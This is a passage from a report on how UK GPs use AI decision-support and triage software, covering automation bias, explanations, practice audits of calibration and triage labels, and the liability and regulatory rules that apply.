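| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Symptoms and signs coded per patient | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| Length of consultation | 13.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The odds ratio for a correct working diagnosis was 1.41 (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). The GPs did not order significantly more tests, and the actors were equally satisfied with both kinds of consultation. The extra coding could also make later risk scores more accurate.

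The software always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers tested for this by checking whether GPs improved from one patient to the next within each session. They found no statistically clear improvement, but both estimates were in the direction of improvement and too imprecise to rule out a practice effect.

The researchers designed the diagnostic support to appear early because first impressions tend to last. In their earlier work, GPs who did not mention cancer as a possibility after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it by the end. A list of 20 diagnoses can prompt a GP to consider one she would have overlooked, whereas a single score or "routine" label offers no alternatives and may discourage her from looking for any. The simulation therefore supports showing a list of possibilities early, but it provides little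 evidence on when to show a score and did not test how GPs would respond to misleading suggestions.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only one that compared showing clinicians the AI's advice before and after they made their own assessment. Clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the advice first. Making an assessment first also does not fully protect GPs from wrong advice. In Goddard's prescribing experiment, GPs wrote a prescription before seeing the advice and still changed some right answers to wrong ones.

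If staff record a quick judgement before they see a score or triage label, the practice can later count how often the software changed their minds and check whether the change was right. Without that record, the practice can't tell whether staff agreed with the software or deferred to it.

### Explanations, certainty and training

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by having the software explain its output. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. They sometimes helped clinicians see that advice was wrong, but in three studies they made wrong advice more persuasive.

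One reason may be that many explanations are reconstructions that a second program produces after the prediction. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A GP using a simple risk calculator has a better test, which is to change one input, such as smoking, and see how far the score moves.

Explanations that make doctors compare alternatives look more promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one system that presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and another that showed similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

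Software can also display a level of certainty with its output. Jackson and colleagues found two studies of this. In one, displaying the level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it was high. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low. A risk score needs a different kind of warning, because a score of 2% already expresses uncertainty about whether the patient has cancer but doesn't show whether the estimate is based on thousands of similar patients or a handful.

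The evidence for general training in AI is weak. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it, and greater knowledge of AI either made no difference to performance or was associated with worse decisions. More specific instructions may work better. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper about recruitment software, cites flight-simulator experiments in which people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. Participants also did better if they had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system. But the Australian medical students were given similar encouragement and still missed many wrong alerts, so telling people to check does not reliably prevent these errors.

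In the simulators, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A practice should therefore not assume that a triage label is safe just because both a receptionist and a nurse have seen it.

Doctors may also underestimate how easily advice can sway them. In a survey reported by Pulse, only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it, but most of the GPs in Goddard's experiment did so at least once.

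Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the AI. A practice can produce some of that feedback itself.

### Checks for the whole practice

Checking a model against many patients can reveal faults that can't be seen in a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a c-statistic of 0.63, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

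A practice can check calibration by adding up its patients' predicted risks and comparing the total with the number who had the outcome. If 200 patients have an average predicted risk of 45%, about 90 should have the outcome, though chance variation will usually put the number somewhere between 76 and 104. If only 60 patients have it, either the scores are too high or the practice's care has prevented some events, and the practice cannot tell which from the count alone.

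Comparing predicted with actual cases works less well for rare outcomes. If 500 patients have an average cancer risk of 2%, the practice should expect 10 cancers, but 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. Twenty such practices that pooled their results would expect 200 cancers and could be suspicious of a total below 173 or above 227. They would also have enough patients to compare age bands and perhaps ethnic groups. The count must include patients with low scores, or it will leave out the people the model missed.

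For triage, a practice can read a random sample of the requests that the software labelled routine. A doctor who reads ten each working day, at one minute each, will read 300 in six weeks. If none is urgent, the true share of urgent requests among those labelled routine is probably below 1%. That would rule out a serious fault but could miss a smaller one. In the invented practice where the tool missed two urgent requests among 884 labelled routine, a sample of 300 would have only about an even chance of including at least one of them. Twenty such practices reading 300 each would expect to find about 14 in total.

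Whoever reads the requests should not know how the software labelled them, so the practice could mix in some that the software marked urgent. The practice should also have the requests read on the day they arrive, when finding an urgent one can still help the patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests auditing how often clinicians override the software, although nobody has yet shown that this improves safety. The practice would also need to know what happened to the patients, since staff may agree with a tool without checking it.

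### Who is responsible for a wrong decision

Many GPs are unsure what is expected of them when they use AI. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), surveyed 2,108 UK GPs in 2025. It found that 28% used AI tools in their clinical work: 13% used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves and 4% used both. Of those who described their use, 28% used AI to support clinical decisions, which is about 8% of all the GPs surveyed. Using AI to write notes was much more common.

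*Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (RCGP, 2025) reports that 89% of the GPs who did not use AI and 80% of those who did were worried about legal and professional liability. Across the whole survey, 84% were concerned about a lack of regulatory oversight. The RCGP describes GPs as facing a "wild west" because national guidance is inconsistent. Some of the NHS's regional boards forbid all use of AI, while others encourage GPs to try it.

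In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Those who create, test and update a tool remain responsible for that work. Doctors must also report incidents in which medical software puts or could put a patient at risk. The health service magazine HSJ (2026) reported that the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints without a full investigation.

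NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, expects that a patient who suffers harm is more likely to sue the practice than the software company, although a manufacturer may be liable if its product fails. It advises practices to make sure their contracts let them recover money from the supplier.

English courts judge negligence mainly by whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether there is a logical basis for acting that way. No case has yet settled how this applies to AI. A GP could face criticism for following a wrong score or for ignoring a right one. NHS Resolution therefore advises clinicians to check an AI result before acting on it and to record why they followed or overrode it. Practices should also log which version of a tool they use and monitor it for "drift", a gradual change in performance.

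A note such as "score 2%, normal colonoscopy last month, no referral" would show what the GP weighed, whereas "low score, no referral" would show only that she had read the number.

Software that estimates a patient's risk or urgency may be a medical device, regulated by the MHRA under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The NHS standard DCB0129 also requires the manufacturer of health software to identify and control the risks to patients, and a second standard, DCB0160, requires the organisation that introduces the software to do the same for its own setting. Doctors can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians don't know it covers AI devices.

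These rules are likely to change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, published 44 recommendations in September 2026. They include staff training and clearer contracts between manufacturers and health providers, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that this acceptance did not immediately change the law. The MHRA plans to focus more on checking products after they enter use, when a practice's own counts could be most valuable.

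Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act does not generally apply to English practices, but a company that sells the same high-risk tool in the EU will have to comply.
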